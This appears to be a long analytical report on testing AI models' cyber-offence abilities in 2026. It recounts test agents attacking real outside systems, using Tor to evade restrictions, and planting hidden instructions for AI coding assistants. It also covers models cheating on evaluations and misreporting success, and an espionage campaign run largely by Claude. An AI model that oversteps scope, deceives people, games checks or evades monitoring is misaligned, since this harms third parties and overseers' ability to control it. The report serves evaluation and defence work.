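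The agent also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. None of the serious attempts worked. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm as a result.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, tried to get around account and request limits, and registered with outside network services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held exploit code for software inside the range. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted the server.

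Mythos 5's 9 out of 43 would put its true rate between about 10% and 36% if the runs had been independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. On a shared internet, one run can change the next, as happened in RAND's retest when a model benefited from another's half-finished attack. This makes both success rates and misbehavior rates unreliable.

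On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had started up to three days earlier, and the general monitoring that caught it wasn't designed to watch the evaluation. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, it might have continued for longer.

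### Why the agents went out of bounds

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to finish the task. Nobody told them to deceive anyone. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible to solve within the intended scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions needed for the intended solution.

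The prompt was also incomplete. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI adds that the prompt did not specifically prohibit social engineering (manipulating people), because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. A human security tester would surely have understood that a list of permitted simulated networks did not include a stranger's software project, but an evaluator can't assume that a model will infer this or act on it.

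It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers, whom it called "personas", were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but less strongly.

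A model's written belief that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it would have stopped if it had believed the setting was real. The incident shows that a model may attempt deception nobody requested. It is much weaker evidence of how good the model is at deception, since the main attempt was against one project and failed. AISI thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

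### Escapes from other tests

AISI had opened the connection on purpose, whereas Irregular had meant to run its CTF-style tests offline. OpenAI says that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the trouble to one scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access a production database. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. The instructions included both the name and the correct addresses inside the simulation, and in nearly every run the model stayed inside it. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, extracted login details and got into a real database. The site lacked several common protections, so Irregular is reasonable not to treat these break-ins as evidence of unusual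 skill.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems, all in tests built by the same evaluation partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that in one case Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a domain name with the fictional target. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Irregular does not name the customers involved, but says that all the disclosures after the first, on 30 July, concern the same underlying issue.

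These cases combined a technical error with a false statement in the prompt. A model told it is offline has some reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the game. The error also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered in August while staff were collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

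Irregular says this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. At a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would contain no such case about 61% of the time, so finding none is little reassurance. It is also hard to catch these cases with automatic filters, because most of the behavior in a hacking test looks malicious.

OpenAI's incident earlier in July was different because its models got past controls meant to keep them offline. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* says that the models were working on ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into exploits, in an isolated research environment. They found a way onto the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark. Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging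 Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models compromised four services in all. Correcting a network setting would not have prevented the incident. The experts Alspach interviewed argued for air-gapped testing, with no connection to outside networks.

### Broken rules and inflated scores

A model that looks for information about its own test can make its score unreliable as well as harm outside systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. AISI used another language model to read the full record of each attempt and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat in at least some attempts, without being prompted to. This monitor misses some cases, so AISI's figures are minimums. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than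 weaker ones, so AISI thinks cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on its ability.

The models cheated by searching online for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target, or probing the marking software to see if it would leak the answer. When asked about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

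Shortcuts distort scores most on the hardest tasks. Suppose a model uses a shortcut to get the flag in 10% of the attempts it would otherwise fail. On an easy task that it solves 90 times in 100 without shortcuts, this adds one success. On a hard task that it solves only twice in 100, it adds about ten, raising the score from 2% to about 12%. Developers rely on hard tasks to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so inflated scores could do the most damage there.

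Testers can make the opposite error if they mark every attempt with cheating as a failure, since a model that took an easier shortcut may still have been able to solve the task honestly. Rerunning the task with the shortcut closed is the fairest remedy, but evaluators often lack the time before a release. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published scores by hand, and as far as they know, no successful cheating remains in them. The design of The Last Ones makes cheating easier to spot, because an agent that reached the database without passing the marked steps would stand out. A range with no planned route gives reviewers less to compare against. Zero Energy's misconfigured router, for instance, gave the models an opening its designers had not intended, and using it was a legitimate part of the attack.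 Only the stated scope of a hacking test separates ingenuity from cheating, so a vague scope makes the score harder to interpret.

One of AISI's examples resembled the July incident. In an earlier cyber test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI published this account four days before the July runs began. Those runs again had open internet access, and some had a faulty prompt. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

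### The pause and the new safeguards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Anthropic also suspended outside cyber testing of its unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company briefly stopped its in-house tests too. According to Reuters, Anthropic had resumed the outside tests by 31 August, after a pause of several weeks.

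AISI took longer. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute, with help from the NCSC, had finished a first phase of changes and could resume most evaluations. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. The August report had promised monitoring that could block an out-of-scope action as it happened, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

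Open internet access used to be AISI's default for cyber tests. Staff now have to justify it, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that it is no longer standard. The Zero Energy runs in November were offline.

In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model doesn't behave as expected. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. A better prompt might have prevented some of the July actions, but blocking the network's access to GitHub would have prevented all of those that took place there. A program can also check whether traffic is going to a permitted address much more easily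 than it can judge whether a hacking attempt is within the rules.

### What a sealed test cannot measure

Sealing the range off from the internet barely limits tests of attacks that stay inside one network. An agent can still search machines, use stolen logins, move through the network and try to keep its access, and the Astra models' results on Zero Energy show how much ability an offline test can reveal. Sealing does limit tests of reconnaissance, the use of outside services and deception.

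Reading is the easiest of these to restore. Evaluators could give agents a saved copy of technical documentation, public code and common tools, and refresh it before each run. The copy would have to be very recent to match the fastest attacks, because the fix that led Sol to a flaw in Irregular's July tests was less than an hour old when the test began. Running the same range with and without the copy would show how much of a model's score depends on looking things up, which nobody has yet established for AISI's ranges.

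Outside services are harder to imitate well. A mock code-hosting site is simple enough to build, but the real GitHub has request limits, terms of service and wary users. Those obstacles pushed the July agent to use Tor, and its use of Tor exposed it. A mock site without those obstacles would make the attack look easier to carry out and harder to detect than it is.

Simulated people are the weakest substitute. Irregular's CyScenarioBench already includes simulated employees, but a language model playing an employee may be easier or harder to fool than a tired, busy maintainer. Testers would need to send the same deceptive messages to volunteers, who had agreed to receive them without knowing when, and adjust the simulation until the simulated people responded as the volunteers did.

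A model may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation. This is a serious problem for predicting what a model will do unasked. It matters less for measuring what a malicious user could do, because the tester can instruct the model to deceive the simulated employee, as such a user would. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in their follow-up tests. The competing explanations are better training and awareness of being tested. In September, however, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

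Some live testing could continue if a person approved every outgoing action, but not on the scale of a normal evaluation. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If 1,000 runs each made 20 outside requests and a reviewer spent one minute on each request, the review would take about 333 hours, or nearly three days of round-the-clock work for five people. A dozen supervised runs would be feasible. They would be too few to give a precise success rate, but they could show whether agents on the real internet do something that the sealed version of the range makes impossible.

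## Recorded attacks as a check on the tests

Real attackers work on the live internet, where nobody reviews their requests and their targets have real employees and security staff. Records of their attacks can therefore show whether the test results were broadly right. The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

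### How GTG-1002 divided the work

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small jobs, handed them to several copies of the model, and tracked each attack's progress. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate by itself.

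A person chose the target. Claude then mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. Claude waited for a person's approval before using the exploit to break in. People also authorised the use of stolen logins and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on the results.

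Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of its requests. This estimate measures activity, but a step that takes only a few minutes, such as choosing the target or throwing out a false lead, can decide whether an attack succeeds.

Claude produced many false leads. It claimed to have logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported. AISI had seen similar false reports in RepliBench.

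Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group got into one target in six to ten. The true number may be higher, because Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that attackers can spread their work over several AI providers, so that each sees only a fragment.

### Doubts about the account

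Independent analysts, as summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, thought the group's tools were unsophisticated and that the orchestration and volume were new. Anthropic similarly describes the tools as mostly standard open-source ones, such as scanners and password crackers. The disagreement is about how large an advance this was.

Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that AI companies under heavy financial pressure mix small improvements in their models with alarming announcements about what the models could do. They don't make this charge about GTG-1002 specifically, but it is a fair reason for caution when a developer is the only source for a reported attack. Anthropic did not name any victims or publish network addresses or file signatures that other companies could have used to look for the same intruders in their own logs.

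On the other hand, admitting that spies used its product to get into government agencies is embarrassing for a company, and the invented logins make the product look bad. The general account (many targets, mostly automated work, few successes) is more trustworthy than the 80–90% figure.

### Why the attackers succeeded before the models did

No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's corporate range, when GTG-1002 was active. In March 2026, about six months later, the NCSC reported that the best public models got through more than half of a simulated company attack, but that none finished it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models did worst at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range that April. AI-run intrusions were already under way almost seven months earlier, so the models' failures on the range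 did not mean that such intrusions were still to come.

The number of targets explains part of this. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on any one network, ten test runs would all fail about 60% of the time, and the testers would report that the model could not do it. The same model attacking 30 companies would succeed against at least one about 79% of the time.

Thirty companies also differ from one another, unlike ten runs on one range. Some can be broken into without reverse engineering, so an attacker whose model is bad at reverse engineering can give up on the others.

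Human checks probably matter even more. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would, on its own, complete a 32-step chain in about 3% of attempts, and three attempts would raise its chance of success only to about 10%. If a person checked the work after every eight steps and sent the model back to the start of that stretch when something had gone wrong, allowing up to three tries per stretch, the chance would rise to about 44%. This generously assumes that the person catches every error and that each retry is as good as the first. But it shows how a few minutes of checking can make up for a lot of unreliability, particularly in a model that reports success when it has failed.

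GTG-1002's framework also helped the model in much the same way as Incalmo had. A spy who steals one useful database and then gets stuck before step 32 has still gained something, but AISI would record an incomplete run.

### The rise in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, attacks did not visibly rise along with the number of newly found flaws. On 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

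Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two November statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks could have multiplied from a small base without much effect on the total, and victims often need weeks to discover and report an intrusion.

The NCSC attributed the rise to what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs built for authorised security testing that let a model plan and run an attack. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent framework, ARTEX, appeared in the summer. Its developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this had little effect. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control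 panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, tracing malicious use back to at least August. The alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. A second notice on 5 December covered the whole class of tools and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It gave no count of incidents and, as Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes, identified nobody responsible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from break-ins.

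Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold. The role of AI is an inference, since *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve it. The figures can also overcount attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can produce a report from every company that used the provider, but they miss others because they leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

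Some security companies were turning clients away in the autumn because of a surge they blamed on AI, but others disagreed, according to Kobie (2026) in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*.

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited or the hacking tools the agents ran. It thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin reports that the frameworks added speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low cost. CISA also saw a change in the pace of attacks but not in the techniques used.

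This should give little comfort, since the intruder at the dental wholesaler also used an old flaw. If the wholesaler's customer records are worth £2,000 to a thief and an attack has a 5% chance of getting them, an attempt is worth £100 on average. Twenty hours of a skilled person's time at £50 an hour costs £1,000, so no sensible thief would bother. The NCSC's March figure for one full attempt by a model was about £65, which makes the wholesaler worth attacking even with the same technique and no better chance of success. Businesses that relied on being too small to interest anyone have lost that protection.

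The finding also agrees fairly well with the tests. Most ranges before Zero Energy contained known kinds of weakness, and models learned to get through them by persistence and standard techniques. Models that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 mostly got into real systems by basic means too, such as reusing exposed logins.

No public record yet shows attackers working out new attacks on protected services, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. This is only weak evidence that they can't, because OpenAI restricts what the public can use Astra for, open-weight models are some months behind, and an attacker with a long list of unpatched companies has little reason to do original research.

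### Novices, scale and persistence

The evidence is best on scale, which the tests had hardly touched. A range measures how often a model gets through one network, while these campaigns ran against many at once:

| Campaign | Reported by | Organisations targeted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 | "A handful" of intrusions |
| Storm-0940, 2026 | Microsoft | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 cloud tenants | Privileged access in under three hours in several attacks |
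| Vapor Panda, 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 200 | Malware planted at nine |

A cloud tenant is one customer's separate area of a cloud service. The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't show whether success rates rose or fell. But Vapor Panda had nine victims despite a success rate of less than 5%, which would look like failure on most ranges.

People still chose the targets in the campaigns documented so far, and their time may limit how many they can attack. In Anthropic's two examples, the operator's reviews add up to between 7 and 30 minutes. One person would have needed 3.5 to 15 hours to do both reviews for all 30 targets, and less in practice because most attacks never reached the second. Setting up the framework and checking Claude's false claims would take more time. Irregular considers that checking one of the practical barriers to full autonomy, so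 a model that reported its results accurately would let the same staff attack many more organisations.

The records contain much less evidence about novices. The FBI states in its alert that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets. This is consistent with RAND's retest, but the FBI does not say how many of the attackers were beginners. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and states use the tool. The three groups in the table all have links to China, and two of them to its government, so they are poor examples of unskilled attackers. To measure uplift from real attacks, investigators would need to know what each attacker could have done without AI, but they rarely even know who the attacker was.

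The recorded attacks include persistence, but it is hard to attribute to the model. Claude created a lasting backdoor account in one of Anthropic's examples, and there are signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams for longer operations. According to the NCSC, some of the autumn attacks left a foothold for further activity by agents or people (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). None of these accounts shows how long the access lasted or whether it survived an attempt to remove it. If human teams took over after the break-in, they may have been responsible for any persistence.

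### Attacks that nobody records

The NCSC's finding about novelty comes from incidents that somebody noticed, and novel attacks are probably harder to notice. If victims noticed 60% of 100 attacks through old flaws and 10% of 20 attacks by new methods, investigators would see 60 old-flaw attacks and two new-method ones. New methods would then make up 3% of recorded attacks but 17% of all attacks.

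Even when a victim notices an attack, it can be hard to tell whether AI was involved. Irregular observes that GTG-1002's commands and scans would have looked like the work of a busy internal engineer. PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reports that officials thought China-affiliated hackers were "most likely" behind those two breaches, but identifying hackers doesn't establish which tools they used. Timing can also mislead. The FBI issued its ARTEX alert during a run of large US outages, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting them.

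Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 in detail because the group used a commercial service that recorded its requests. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no such record with a developer. If attackers continue to move to open-weight models, investigators will have to reconstruct the model's part in an attack from the victim's logs, which make it much harder to tell which decisions a person made.

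## Who else was asking, and what the answers changed

Records of real attacks would exist even if nobody had tested a model. Anthropic would probably still have noticed GTG-1002, and the NCSC would still have seen AI-assisted attacks rise in autumn 2026. Universities and security companies were also testing models for their own reasons. The tests by institutes and safety evaluators were therefore useful only if people learned something from them sooner than they would have from these other sources, or if more people learned it.

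When would a similarly good answer to each of the five offense questions have appeared, and who could have read it, if there had been no AISI, no CAISI, no offense tests by developers' risk teams, and no outside studies commissioned by any of these groups? The models, attackers, victims, universities, security companies and intelligence agencies stay the same in this comparison. Who could have read the answer matters because one kept inside an intelligence agency would not help the dental wholesaler's contractor.

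### Others who asked

There is good evidence that somebody would have tested models on whole networks anyway. In February 2025, Ghanem explained why AISI had moved from adapting public CTFs to building its own ranges. Singer and colleagues published results on ten simulated networks in the first half of that year. Most of them worked at Carnegie Mellon, but one worked at Anthropic, so the study is only partly an example of outside work.

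Outside researchers were ahead of AISI in testing AI against active defenders. Fudan University's AgentCyberRange included a simulated defender in some ranges, and Balassone and colleagues set AI attackers against AI defenders. In November, Zero Energy still had nobody responding to alerts. In 2024, well before RAND's trial began, Meta had measured how much a chatbot helps novices.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

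The broadest commercial attempt was *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, an American defense and technology contractor. Published no earlier than mid-August, it ranks 18 American and Chinese models by their average score on two kinds of work.

The first is finding bugs in compiled programs without the source code. Each model examined a small program with a planted flaw and a large, widely used software library with a real, previously unseen flaw. The second is an attack on a corporate network that runs Active Directory. Booz Allen divided the attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement, and control of the network's central login system. Models attacked both with a login, such as one stolen from an employee, and without one. Their only scaffold was the ability to type commands on an attacking machine.

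These are some of the results:

| Model | Bug-finding score | Attack-chain score | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of logins | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of logins | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of logins | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of logins | 37 |
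| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 34 | Credential access | 17 |

Mythos took control of the network in every attempt that began with a login. It was also the only model to succeed without one, though apparently not every time. If the two conditions count equally and full control is worth 100 points, its score of 86 implies a score of about 72 without a login.

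The two halves of the index are more informative than their average. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 both score 38 overall, but Muse Spark took over the network even though its bug-finding score was about half of Kimi K3's. Eight of the 18 models scored zero for bug-finding, and seven of those eight still got into the network. This is some of the most direct evidence that a bug-finding test poorly predicts what a model can do in an intrusion.

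Booz Allen's index defines its foothold stage as establishing persistence and a stable presence, but describes no test of that persistence, such as a restart or an attempt to remove the intruder. Its chart of how far each model got without a login omits this stage. The firm calls the network "defended", and it used intrusion sensors to help check what the models had done, but it doesn't describe anyone responding to them in the ranked runs.

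Booz Allen writes that models of every kind did almost perfectly on the planted flaw, which is hard to reconcile with eight scores of zero. The firm repeated each test but doesn't say how many times, so readers can't tell whether the gap between Opus 4.8's 50 and Muse Spark's 56 is meaningful. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, yet the firm reports that "Claude Sonnet" with a good scaffold rivalled Mythos. If this was the same model, its rank reflects the lack of that scaffold more than its ability.

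Booz Allen sells technology to the US military and other parts of the government, and it recommends that the country quickly acquire more AI for both attack and defense. It also reports that its "counter-AI playbooks" reduced attackers' success by more than 95%. That would be an important result about active defenders, but Booz Allen doesn't describe the experiment, so no one can check it. Its ranking is more believable than its case for buying more AI, partly because the ranking resembles AISI's findings. Booz Allen published no method for its forecast that within six months most models will be able to complete the whole chain.

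### A market with few buyers

SpecterOps is stronger evidence that the skills existed in the private sector. It built AISI's first ranges, so AISI did not have to work out how to build them itself. The company sells cyber ranges for testing AI, with dozens of ready-made scenarios based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. It also hosts the ranges and can run many copies at once.

But the customers SpecterOps describes are government agencies assessing national security threats and AI companies deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. These are mostly the groups missing from the counterfactual. Irregular depends on similar customers. Without them, both companies would still have had the expertise, but much less reason to use it on language models. SpecterOps could have kept selling ranges for training people.

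A company that sells ranges may also be slow to announce that its ranges have become too easy. An April brochure from SpecterOps (2026) describes the company's ranges as places "where AI limitations become measurable". The same month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones.

### What outsiders could not get

The strongest argument for the institutes is their access to models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, as Constantin reports, and OpenAI launched it on 17 November. A university could not have started before the launch, and would then have faced the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for AISI. Booz Allen ran into this problem when OpenAI's general model refused to carry out a stealthy attack, while a version tuned for security work completed the same task. An outside tester who counts such a refusal as a failure is measuring the safeguards rather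 than the model's ability.

The same problem affects comparisons between open and closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the closed American models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled. With the safeguards on, those models would probably have scored lower, and Kimi K3 would have seemed closer to the best models than it was.

Most outsiders could not use Mythos Preview because Anthropic never put it on general sale. Some large security companies had access and could have built a cyber range to test it, but Anthropic had given them the model for defensive work.

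Funding matters most for uplift studies. RAND's trial took up to 1,256 hours of volunteers' time (157 people for eight hours each), and its main estimates were not statistically significant, which a company would find hard to sell. Commercial developers do sometimes fund such work. Meta paid for a similar study in 2024, but it had a weaker design and fewer than half as many volunteers.

AISI has also published results that a business might have withheld, including the attacks its own test agents made on outsiders, the weaknesses models found in its research platform, and the router error that undermined part of Zero Energy. This record makes its other results easier to believe, though nobody outside AISI can tell whether it publishes everything.

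Repeated measurement is hard to replace. AISI has tracked cyber skill since 2023, first by questioning models in chat, then with CTFs and finally with ranges. Its charts for the easier CTFs begin with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022. Someone starting in August 2026 could rank 18 current models, as Booz Allen did, but could not measure how fast models had improved without testing older ones, some of which may no longer be available.

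### How much earlier the answers came

Comparing dates gives a rough estimate of the lead for each of the five questions. The one about hardened or watched networks takes up two rows, because the lead is different for each half:

| Offense question | Institute or commissioned test | Nearest work by others | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a whole attack | AISI, April 2026 | Booz Allen, August 2026 or later | About four months |
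| Spreading across machines | AISI's first ranges | Carnegie Mellon, first half of 2025 | None |
| Beating a hardened network with no planted route | AISI, December 2026 | No clear equivalent | Unknown |
| Beating an active defender | None so far | Fudan and Balassone and colleagues, 2026 | None; others were first |
| Keeping access through clean-up | None so far | None so far | None |
| Helping novices | RAND, May 2026 | Meta, 2024, with a weaker design | Unknown, possibly years |

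The four months in the first row could be too long or too short. Other groups may have held off on whole-attack tests because AISI was already doing them, so without AISI they would have started sooner. Or AISI's results may have encouraged them, and they would have started later. Booz Allen introduces its index with GTG-1002 and the July attack on Hugging Face, not with AISI's ranges, so the firm might well have built the index without AISI's work.

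Four months is a long time in this field. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models can handle grows by about 80% in four months. Four months is also the short end of AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by the end of that month. Without AISI, the first public test of a model finishing a whole attack alone might have appeared only after people could download such a model.

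The lead is much smaller if only the institutes disappear and developers keep testing their own models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the 244-page report that Anthropic published about the model, so the public would still have known in April that it was unusually capable. AISI would then have contributed a check by an organization that wasn't selling the model, which is useful when a developer's alarming claims also promote its product.

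### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. According to Anthropic (2026), the first organisations in its access programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reports that about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own systems and open-source code.

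Anthropic said it was concerned about how good the model was at finding and exploiting flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski report Anthropic's claim that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser without help. Giving software makers early access addresses that concern by letting them fix bugs before attackers find them, but it would do little for a company whose weakness is a reused password.

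AISI's published evaluation refers to the announcement, so it was published too late to have influenced the decision. AISI may have shared results privately beforehand, but on the public evidence, the restriction was based on bug-finding, exploit-building and Anthropic's own judgement.

### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

OpenAI similarly based its September rating of Astra on its own exploit-building tests, the zero-days Astra found, and the supervised attacks on real products. OpenAI did not mention an AISI range. Irregular's more cautious findings gave OpenAI little reason to rate Astra higher.

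AISI's Zero Energy results support the rating but came three months after it. They could have influenced OpenAI's November rating of GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI finished testing that model four days before OpenAI published the rating. By then, OpenAI had already rated the older Astra Critical.

An accident during a test of offensive ability seems to have changed more than any test score did, and its lesson was about containing models. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back one large training run until 28 August while it put new security requirements in place. It also turned the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test involved, into a trap to test whether a model will attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of those tests, and Astra never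 did. OpenAI now uses additional monitoring on the released Astra model that can stop unauthorised actions.

### Official advice in Britain

The tests have most clearly influenced British advice. In March 2026 the NCSC was already using range results to tell defenders what to expect. Woodward and Rogoyski quote the NCSC's finding that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best model 18 months earlier.

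On 15 April, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis cited AISI's Mythos evaluation in *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They told businesses that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight before. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it referred to the length of isolated tasks that models could complete, not to capabilities in general. The ministers' rate means an eightfold increase over a year, compared with less than sixfold at AISI's rate.

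Six days later, Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) cited the same evaluation but called Mythos Preview "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws, where the ministers had called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence. She left out the evaluation's new result, the completed attack on a whole network. Her letter had more force than the ministers' because she reminded the operators of their existing legal duties and told them to expect Ofcom to check on their progress.

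The NCSC's advice of 1 December depends even more on a test, because it followed directly from Zero Energy. KBY Technologies reports that the agency now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC had cited other evidence earlier. On 3 November, according to Martin, it pointed to the surge in flaws found by software makers, and on 24 November it pointed to attacks it had observed.

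The evidence hardly changed the recommended measures. Kendall and Jarvis said the steps against AI attacks were the same as for traditional ones. Without AISI, ministers would probably still have written to businesses after Anthropic's announcement, with the same recommendations. But they would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of the model's capabilities, and could not have told businesses how fast AI capabilities were improving. Whether those details led more companies to install their updates is unknown.

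### Washington in June

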